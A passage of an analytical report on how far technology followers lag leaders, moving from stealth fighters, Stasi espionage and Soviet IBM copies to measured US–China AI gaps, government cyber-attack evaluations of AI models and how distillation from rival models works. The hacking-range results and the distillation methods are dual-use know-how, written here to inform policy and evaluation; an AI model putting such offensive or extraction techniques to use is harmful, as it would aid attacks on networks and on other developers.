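| Stealth fighter | F-22, December 2005 | J-20, 2017 | About 12 years |

Political scientist Robert Farley, writing in The Diplomat, thought the argument could overturn the usual view that first movers are losing their advantage (*Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property*, 2019). But he objected that China trailed only the United States in stealth.

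The Gillis answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that stealth had spread remarkably slowly. A Soviet physicist had published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and Russia and China had examined an American stealth aircraft lost over Serbia, yet by 2019 no other country had fielded an equal of the F-22. They added that a second-best stealth aircraft may be worth little, since a few loose fasteners can make one visible to radar. They also wrote that the J-15, a Chinese carrier fighter of an older type, had engines so weak that it had to take off with half its fuel or half its missiles, and that faults in its flight software had caused fatal crashes.

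By 2025 the evidence was more mixed. Outside estimates put the J-20 fleet at around 300, more than the number of F-22s, though it is secret whether the J-20 is as hard to detect. A second Chinese stealth fighter, the J-35, had taken off from a new carrier whose catapults also let the J-15 carry heavier loads than a short ramp allowed. Chinese engines had replaced Russian ones in the J-20. But the WS-15, the more powerful engine the J-20's designers had wanted from the start, had not clearly reached squadrons, twenty years after the F-22 entered service with an engine of that class. Farley's point now looks stronger for airframes and the Gillis' for engines, where the hot turbine is still among the hardest parts to make, as it was for the copyists of the Derwent.

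Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the argument with the Gillis in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. One difficulty with the argument is that the two followers started from different positions. Germany in 1906 had steelworks, shipyards and gun makers about as good as Britain's, while China in the 1990s was far behind the United States in almost everything that goes into a fighter. Some of the nine extra years may reflect China's weaker starting position rather than the complexity of the aircraft.

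A long lag also doesn't show that copying saved little time. If China lagged by 12 years but would have needed 14 without any American secrets, the secrets saved it two years, and if it would have needed 25, they saved it 13. In *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, Lewis (2014), an analyst at a Washington think tank, told a US congressional commission that China's J-20 stealth fighter, which first flew in January 2011, would probably have taken "years longer" without espionage. He pointed to wreckage from Serbia in 1999, the theft of stealth research from a US military facility in 2002 and the loss of data on the F-35, a newer stealth fighter, in 2007. He also thought stolen databases were especially useful because they record design changes, test results and how engineers overcame production problems, none of which is visible in a finished aircraft.

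Lewis gave no number of years, and considered foreign investment China's largest source of technology, because Western aircraft firms had trained Chinese workers to build to their standards. The Gillis' claim about time saved therefore remains unproven. Their claim about longer lags is well supported for fighters but may not hold for other weapons. Stealth fighters are among the hardest things to copy, and a study that began with drones or short-range missiles might have found shorter lags.

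### East German espionage in sixteen industries

The best measurement of what theft does for a follower comes from East Germany. The foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, the East German security service, kept an electronic record of every piece of scientific and technical information its informants in the West delivered. The record survived the state's collapse by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, a working paper by Glitz and Meyersson (2017), uses its 189,725 entries from 1968 to 1989. Each entry has a date, a source and keywords such as "Optics" or "IBM", which the two economists used to assign the items to sixteen industries.

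The record lists 2,968 informants, whose contributions varied widely. Half delivered four items or fewer, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344. About two thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to a sector concerned computers and electronics.

They then asked whether an industry that received more stolen information caught up faster. Their measure was *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In simplified form, their equation is

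change in log(A_W / A_E) = ρ × (S / Y) + other factors,

where A_W and A_E are West and East German productivity in an industry, S is the number of items received over three years and Y is the industry's output in East Germany. The change on the left is over the following three years. The other factors include patent applications, the size of the gap at the start, and anything constant in an industry or common to all industries in a year. A negative ρ means that spying narrowed the gap. The estimate was −0.049, so an increase in S / Y of 1.4 items per million euros, one standard deviation, narrowed the log gap by about 0.07.

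The Stasi might have spied most where East Germany was about to catch up anyway, or where it was falling behind. Glitz and Meyersson therefore re-estimated the effect using only the variation in stolen information that came from informants already in place in 1970, and then only the variation that came from informants who stopped reporting. The estimated effect was larger both times, but the increase was not statistically significant. They also found that the stolen information did not predict how eighteen other developed countries, which never received it, gained on West Germany.

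Glitz and Meyersson estimate in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) that, without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 simulation, which predates the published version, gave an effect about half as large, so its size is less certain than its direction.

In electronics, the most heavily targeted industry, theft slowed East Germany's decline relative to West Germany. According to the 2017 paper, West German productivity in the industry was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, and would have reached 6.6 times without espionage. Theft could also be slow. In November 1986 the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The deliveries the paper lists came between May and September 1988, at least eighteen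 months later.

An extra item of information helped most in industries that were already close to West German productivity. The effect in the closest quarter of cases was six times that in the third-closest quarter, and in the furthest quarter it was too small to distinguish from zero. This supports Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity but fits less well with the idea that followers in the middle gain most. The closest quarter presumably included food, petroleum refining and utilities, where East Germany was roughly level with the West, and these industries are a poor guide to copying a fighter or a missile.

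The study provides no direct evidence about weapons. "Military Technology" is the second most common keyword in the Stasi's record, with 12,471 uses listed in Glitz and Meyersson's appendix, but the study's sixteen industries do not include the military or aerospace. The productivity gap also cannot be converted into a lag in years. At West Germany's average rate of productivity growth in that period, the gap between the two countries equalled about 125 years of growth, which is far too long to be the technological lag of a country that was building computers.

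The great strength of the Stasi records is that they hardly suffer from the bias of studying only thefts that became known, because clerks recorded useless items along with useful ones. Most histories of espionage begin with a spy who was caught or a copy that somebody recognised. Most of the items the Stasi recorded were of little use, and the benefit came mainly from the few that evaluators called "very valuable", under three per cent of those they rated. A historian who studied only that group would greatly overestimate the value of a typical stolen document.

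### Machines with and without training

In the 1950s, besides helping China with missiles, the Soviet Union sold it the equipment for a large part of its heavy industry, partly on credit. Chinese and Soviet planners intended each new plant to duplicate a Soviet one, with Soviet machinery and about three years of training from Soviet experts. But fires, floods and railway accidents delayed the machinery, and the experts had to wait for translators to learn Chinese. When Moscow withdrew its experts in July 1960, some plants had received everything and others nothing. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, used these differences between plants to separate the effect of hardware from that of know-how.

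A study of Soviet technology transfer to China followed 304 steel plants for four decades. Of these, 98 had received both machinery and training, 91 machinery only, and 115 neither. Before the transfers, the three groups had similar output, staff and growth, and all used old Chinese equipment. Three of the plants were meant to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. Baotou received its furnace and instructors, while Tangshan received the furnace but its instructors had to go home before they arrived. Taiyuan received neither, because a fire destroyed its furnace before delivery. A Western visitor in the early 1960s admired the quality control at Baotou, but saw workers at Tangshan "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and producing enormous amounts of scrap.

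| Years after the transfer | Machinery only, compared with neither | Machinery and training, compared with machinery only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No significant gain in output | 7.9% more output |
| 7 | 12% more output, the peak | Gap still widening |
| 20 | No significant gain | 19.1% more output |
| 40 | – | 48.7% more output |

The number of workers and the amounts of coke and iron did not differ significantly between the groups, so the trained plants got more steel from similar inputs. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with foreign industry, the trained plants also developed new processes and eventually replaced the Soviet machines with better ones. Plants that had received only machinery upgraded no more than those that had received nothing.

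Data from a planned economy require some caution because managers had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li used internal reports that industry peers checked, and they measured output in tons of steel, which plants had to deliver to other state firms. Their comparison also avoids the usual selection problem because it includes plants that received nothing.

The study concerns steel and an ally that wanted the recipient to succeed. It measures how much a plant produced rather than how many years it was behind the Soviet Union. The difference in timing still applies to weapons. Gains from hardware alone took more than two years to appear and were gone within twenty, so a follower that captures or buys a weapon may close the gap for one generation and fall behind again in the next. The training, which covered mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as how to run the machines, would be hard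 to steal.

### What Soviet collection saved

The Soviet Union also kept accounts of what it stole. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer in the branch that collected science and technology, gave French intelligence about 4,000 pages of secret documents. The French called him "Farewell" and shared the papers with Washington. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) probably made much of their content public, though it does not name Vetrov. The CIA seems to have written the report. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, the agency's deputy director for intelligence told a recipient that the unnamed authors' "graphics and style" might look familiar.

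The assessment describes how weapons designers ordered technology. They sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, which set a price limit for each and assigned it to the KGB, military intelligence or another collector. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests. They brought in over 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents. Soviet projects used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents.

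The ministries reported that this had saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs over the five years, or a little over $2 billion at the assessment's own rate for research work. Congress heard "conservative" estimates of far more than $100 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*. The two figures may cover different periods and kinds of cost, but that hardly explains a more than fortyfold difference. The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year to buy equipment and documents, or about 2.5 billion over the same five years. It can't have spent all of this, since collectors met only about a third of the requests each year, but it isn't clear from these figures that the programme saved money.

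The American analysts concluded that Western technology could shorten a Soviet project by up to two years if it was well advanced and up to five if it was at an early stage. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved five years. Soviet designers used the component layout, signal-processing methods and terrain-mapping methods from these documents in a new fighter radar. Research on a new generation of fuses was shortened by two years.

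Yet the same analysts wrote that the basic time for fielding advanced Soviet weapons "remains about the same". Both statements can be true. Research may not have been on the critical path, so finishing it early didn't help if the aircraft or factory wasn't ready. Or the designers may have used the time saved to attempt something better. The assessment's evidence fits the second explanation better, because it found that theft let Soviet forces field more sophisticated weapons and that far more projects gained in technical level than in speed. A programme that takes as long as before but produces a better radar still shortens the lag, since the follower reaches that level of capability sooner than it would have, but this gain doesn't appear in a comparison of project lengths.

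The ministries had reasons to report large savings, as the analysts noted, and a US government that wanted tighter export controls had reasons to publish them. The VPK's accounts include thefts that Western authorities had never detected, which avoids one bias. But the people who judged the benefits had ordered the material, and nobody compared the projects that used it with similar projects that did not. The five-year figure for the F-18 radar is therefore best read as the Soviet designers' own estimate of how much time the documents saved. It is probably also one of the largest cases, since the analysts chose it as an outstanding success.

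### Soviet copies of IBM computers

The Soviet Union's most ambitious copy was of the IBM System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964 and first delivered in 1965. Every model, from small to large, could run the same programs. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build machines that would run them too, called the Unified System or Ryad. They copied the *architecture*, the set of instructions a program can give the machine, but largely had to develop the circuits and factories themselves. They wanted to use the enormous amount of software that IBM and its customers had already written.

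Some leading Soviet designers objected to copying. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the fastest Soviet computer, and Bashir Rameev feared that a country copying a machine already several years old would always be behind. They preferred to cooperate with the British firm ICL, which was willing to help. East German engineers already had experience with copying. By 1970 they had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360, according to the 2017 paper by Glitz and Meyersson.

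The dates seem to bear the critics out.

| IBM family | First deliveries | Copy | Production began | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 | 1965 | First Ryad series | About 1972 | About 7 years |
| System/370 | 1971 | Second Ryad series | About 1977 | About 6 years |

In the mid-1970s the VPK was still asking the KGB for technical documents on several System/370 models and information about new IBM projects.

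Copying can save time even if the follower's lag stays the same. A follower that gets each sample one year after the leader's release and needs six years to reproduce it will lag by seven years in every generation. If its own designs would have lagged by nine years, copying saves two years each time. Copying does harm if the follower's own designs would have lagged by less than seven years, or would have eventually done so with practice.

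The Soviet Union kept designing some fast computers of its own, which allows a test of whether copying IBM caused the lag. Lebedev's BESM-6 went into production around 1968 and performed about a million operations a second, a speed IBM's Stretch had reached in 1961. The later Elbrus-2 appeared in the mid-1980s with a peak speed somewhat below that of the American Cray-1 of 1976. The lag of the original designs therefore grew from about seven years to about nine, while that of the copies stayed the same or fell slightly. These comparisons are crude, and the Ryad programme took engineers and factories that the original designs could have used. But the comparisons suggest that the same backward electronics industry held back both kinds of machine, and that copying was not the main reason for the lag.

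East Germany provides the best evidence that theft can displace a follower's own research. In the working paper, an increase in stolen information of one standard deviation was associated with a later fall in patent applications equal to about half the East German average, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the effect on productivity. The lost research offset roughly a quarter of the gain from theft, so East Germany was still better off for having spied, at least over those two decades. Lewis suspected a similar effect in China, where easy theft may discourage people from creating intellectual property, but thought that espionage had sped up the country's progress overall.

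Copying is more likely to keep a follower behind when each generation of technology takes longer to reproduce than the last. Soviet factories made a version of Intel's 8080A processor and even kept the American part number. The 1985 assessment by the Office of the Secretary of Defense predicted that copying chips would become much harder, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections on newer chips and master the processes used to make them. Each copy would therefore take longer, and the gap in microelectronics would widen. The assessment made the same argument about complexity as the Gillis more than thirty years before them, but about a single component. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, before anyone could see how far the prediction held.

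## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI

Soviet copies of IBM's computers went into production six or seven years after the originals. By most measurements, Chinese AI models in 2026 trailed American ones by four to eight months. Analysts can track this lag closely because developers release new models every few weeks, but their estimates depend on which test they use and how they convert scores into dates.

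### Turning scores into months

The simplest way to measure the gap is to take the follower's score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, and find when the leader first reached that score. One benchmark is seldom enough, because strong models soon answer nearly every question on an easy one and weak models answer almost none on a hard one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

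The index uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works for AI. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores, so models can share one scale even if they have not all taken the same tests.

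On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which has an ECI score of 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.5. American developers therefore passed Kimi's level between August and November 2025.

| American level used for comparison | Date | Kimi K2.6's lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, just below Kimi | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
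| A point between the two, in proportion to the scores | About 24 September 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, just above Kimi | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |

Small differences in score can change these estimates by months. An earlier table from Epoch AI puts GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October 2025, a third of a point above GPT-5. If GPT-5 Pro is the model just below Kimi, the longest estimate falls from 8.4 months to 6.4. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6's confidence interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and its upper end is above the score of GPT-5.4 Pro, an American model released six weeks earlier. The lag is probably less uncertain than that range suggests, since an error in the scale would shift the scores of neighbouring models together.

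The other common method is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure how many months apart the lines are. This uses more of the data and does not jump with every release, but it smooths out sudden changes. scaling01 applied both methods to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, and repeated both on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Index and method | Kimi K3's lag |
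|---|---|
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Artificial Analysis, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis, trend lines | 2.9 months |

The estimated gap depended more on the choice of index than on the method. Kimi K3 is good at short programming jobs and at agent tasks, which models carry out with software tools. Tests of these two skills make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind an American model seven months older.

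All of these figures measure how long ago American models were at Kimi K3's level. The lag can also be measured forwards, as the time Chinese models will take to reach today's best American level. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which was far stronger than earlier models. scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match it 8.6 to 11 months after its release, depending on whether Moonshot kept to its own trend or the Chinese average. A sudden advance by the leader lengthens the forward lag but leaves the backward one unchanged. The forward lag is a forecast, like the Western estimates of the Soviet bomb, and nobody can check it until the follower catches up.

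### Estimates of the overall gap

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 came from an American developer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate uses scores through December 2025.

Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. This roughly measures the gap between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

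A lag of four months looks short, however, for the eight-point difference in scores that Edwards and Emberson report. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about as much, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. Matching Kimi K2.6 to American models with similar scores gave a lag of at least five months, and the same method gives at least five and a half for its predecessor, Kimi K2.5. The lag in the spring of 2026 may therefore have been nearer five to seven months.

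The US government estimated a longer gap for the same spring. Its testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that it was about eight months behind. The model's capability was close to that of GPT-5.

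CAISI also uses item response theory, but it treats each task as a separate exam question and gives the five fields equal weight. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about fourteen times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a kind of task nine times out of ten, DeepSeek V4 should solve it about four times out of ten.

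DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested a lag of only two months. Its results differ from CAISI's mainly on tests that DeepSeek did not report. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. On three mathematics contests whose problems are public, DeepSeek V4 was never more than three points behind.

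CAISI is not neutral. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and in an earlier study of DeepSeek, CAISI described itself as part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it harder to pick ones that are unflattering to Chinese models.

The gap had narrowed somewhat by the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model six months older.

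Estimates from autumn 2026 vary widely. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, put the gap at about 3 per cent of performance, the smallest on record. A gap in percentage points cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast the leader's score was rising, and it shrinks automatically as both countries' models approach full marks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released later that month, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. But in November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. That warning deserves less weight than the test results because it is a forecast.

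### Tests of hacking

A model's average score in mathematics, science and programming is a poor measure of its value to an armed force. Hacking tests are the closest to a military use among those with published results. They are also unusually good evidence, because two governments have run them on both American and Chinese models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber skills in two ways. Narrow tasks each require one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. In the institute's internal tests, open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

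The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. The upper one comes from a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about twenty computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly twenty hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on this range was longer than seven months, because it did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

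AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They may still be the better guide for military purposes, since a real attack requires many steps in the right order. When a model stalls halfway, the results do not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan.

Later in July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 32 per cent for Kimi K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).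 The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target computer. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. The two most capable American models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The lag therefore depends on whether the milestone is one success or reliable success, as with a bomb's first test and its entry into service.

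An attacker can partly make up for low reliability by trying again. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is about 52 per cent. But the simulated network had no defenders to notice failed attempts, and a real target might be more alert after the first failure.

AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three newer ranges with better security, and published the results on 8 December 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares it with an Anthropic model that represented the closed frontier in June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the institute's figures.

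| Simulated network | Complete attacks by Kimi K3.1 Pro | Complete attacks by Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: basic protections, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: well secured, with no planted route in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which suggests that the lag had not changed much since July. With so few attempts, either model could still be modestly better than the other. The lag was about five months if counted to November, when Moonshot published the weights.

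*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the American model GPT-6 Astra, which was already out when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved Zero Energy in every run it completed. No Chinese model had yet solved Zero Energy, the hardest test of hacking, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. That index alone would therefore have suggested that China was ahead. AISI expects open-weight models to reach the current closed frontier during 2027, which would take longer than four or five months if it happened late in the year.

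Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch AI's method to hacking benchmarks and finds a slightly longer lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai model. Together, the hacking tests support a backward-looking lag of four to seven months, with the longer figures more likely for sustained attacks.

### Sources of error

Some models do better on benchmarks than on similar work. A developer can train a model on problems like those in a well-known test, and the answers to public tests may end up in the training data by accident. Z.ai, for example, rated GLM-5.2 between two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, at programming, but on CAISI's private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, but none for hacking, biology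 or chemistry.

Small choices by the testers also affect the results. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower when the testers left out a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Government testers give every model a fairly simple set of tools, so a military with good engineers could get more out of the same model than these tests show. Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that the danger depends on the whole system, including the tools and the software that directs the model. The company, a defence contractor, sells such systems.

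Unreleased models can make the measured lag too short or too long. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release, and scaling01 estimates that longer safety testing by American companies may hide another month of their lead. Chinese developers may also have better models than they release. Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A version with that data might have done better in AISI's tests, and a Chinese government agency might be able to obtain one. For the American models, by contrast, the testers switched off safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove.

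Even with these corrections, test scores would not explain why the lag is as long as it is. A test measures what a Chinese model can do with whatever help its developers got from theft, distillation, purchases or published research. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The test scores would look the same whether the committee is right or Chinese developers made that progress themselves.

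## Distillation: experiments and reported campaigns

Since February 2026, American companies and government agencies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a very large scale. Some officials consider this the main reason Chinese models have come so close to American ones. Experiments show that distillation works well for some skills, but the number of months it has saved is much harder to estimate.

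### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, uses these probabilities to pick a token, and adds it to the text. Distillation adjusts a weaker model, the student, so that its probabilities come closer to those of a stronger model, the teacher.

A developer who can see only the teacher's written answers begins by collecting questions and sending them to the teacher. It then throws out bad answers, for example by checking the result of a calculation or running a piece of code. Finally it trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token. For each token, training tries to reduce

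loss = −log q(t),

where t is the token the teacher wrote and q(t) is the probability the student gave it. The loss is zero if the student was certain of the teacher's token and grows as the student finds it less likely.

The original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, uses all of the teacher's probabilities:

loss = −Σ p(i) log q(i),

where p(i) and q(i) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a sentence begins "The engine failed because of a broken", and the teacher gives "blade" 60 per cent, "bearing" 30 per cent and "seal" 10 per cent. A written answer contains only one of these words. The full probabilities show the student all three and how likely each is, which it could otherwise learn only from many answers to the same question.

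Outsiders can't use this richer method on a rival's commercial model because, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, the companies don't give customers the necessary probabilities. Developers can use it on their own models or on open-weight ones. Today, "distillation" usually means using one model to write training data for another.

The most valuable outputs include the *chain of thought*, the steps a model writes before its final answer. American developers usually hide these steps so that rivals cannot train on them, though users sometimes get models to display them.

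Distilled answers matter more at some stages of training than at others. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict text from much of the public internet. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it imitates good solutions to problems, and a teacher's answers fit most naturally here. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts hard problems, and training reinforces whatever led to correct results. A teacher can help clean the data for any stage and can grade the attempts in reinforcement learning, but the student has to make those attempts itself.

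### What the experiments found

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. (A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, also called weights.) The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and people often rated their answers as highly as ChatGPT's. But tests of knowledge and coding showed little improvement, except on tasks that the training examples covered well.

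Two years later, students that trained on written-out reasoning did much better. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with reasoning by a Google model and chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on these. Its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 8 to 15. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random raised it only to 11, and training on all 59,000 raised it to 16. A difference of one or two problems could be luck, but the gain from 8 to 15 probably is not.

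A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics. They most likely showed the model how to apply what it had learned in pre-training by working through problems at length and checking its steps. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a follower needs knowledge of its own to absorb a rival's.

The best-known student models came from DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released its reasoning model R1 along with smaller models it had trained on R1's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training data at around 4 billion tokens and compares the student models' scores. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH is a set of contest problems that are mostly easier than those on the AIME.

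| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student based on Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student based on Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student based on Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student based on Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

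Qwen is Alibaba's family of models. The teacher, R1, is larger than it appears in the table, because it has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. The 7-billion-parameter student scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH but almost a third lower on the other two tests.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 also reports an experiment that comes close to testing how much a follower gains from distillation. Its researchers trained another copy of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers. That copy scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled one, and 55.0 on GPQA, against 62.1. Distillation also used far less compute.

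For a much larger model, however, a teacher was less important. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning without any examples of reasoning, and it scored 71.0 per cent on the AIME, compared with R1's 79.8. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, but its score suggests that a developer with a strong base model and enough compute can achieve most of R1's performance without a teacher.

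*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) studied how these effects change with size. The experiments used teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens, and gave the students the teacher's full probabilities. When a teacher already existed, distillation produced a better student for the same compute, up to a limit that rose with the student's size. With enough compute and data, ordinary training caught up. If the developer also had to train the teacher and wanted only one student, ordinary training was better. A teacher that was too far ahead of its student could produce a worse student than a weaker teacher did. These were small models, and nobody outside an American company can see the full probabilities of its best model. But the results fit the position of a Chinese developer, which is short of compute and has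 teachers that others have trained.

Epoch AI finds that models distilled from R1 matched the GPQA scores of ordinary models that had used several times as much pre-training compute. On MATH, the saving was at least a hundredfold. Since distillation may help unusually much on these two tests, Epoch AI also looks at broader examples. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, though distillation was only one of the methods used to build it. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, but doubts that this is enough to make up for the tenfold disadvantage of many Chinese developers.

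### What a student misses, and whether it can pass its teacher

Small student models can store fewer facts, so they tend to do worse on questions that depend on recall. They can also do well on the kinds of problems their developer collected and badly on others. And no set of answers replaces the practice a model gets in reinforcement learning, where a developer has to build thousands of tasks with reliable checks.

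A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 stated that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, answered that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, giving the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example.

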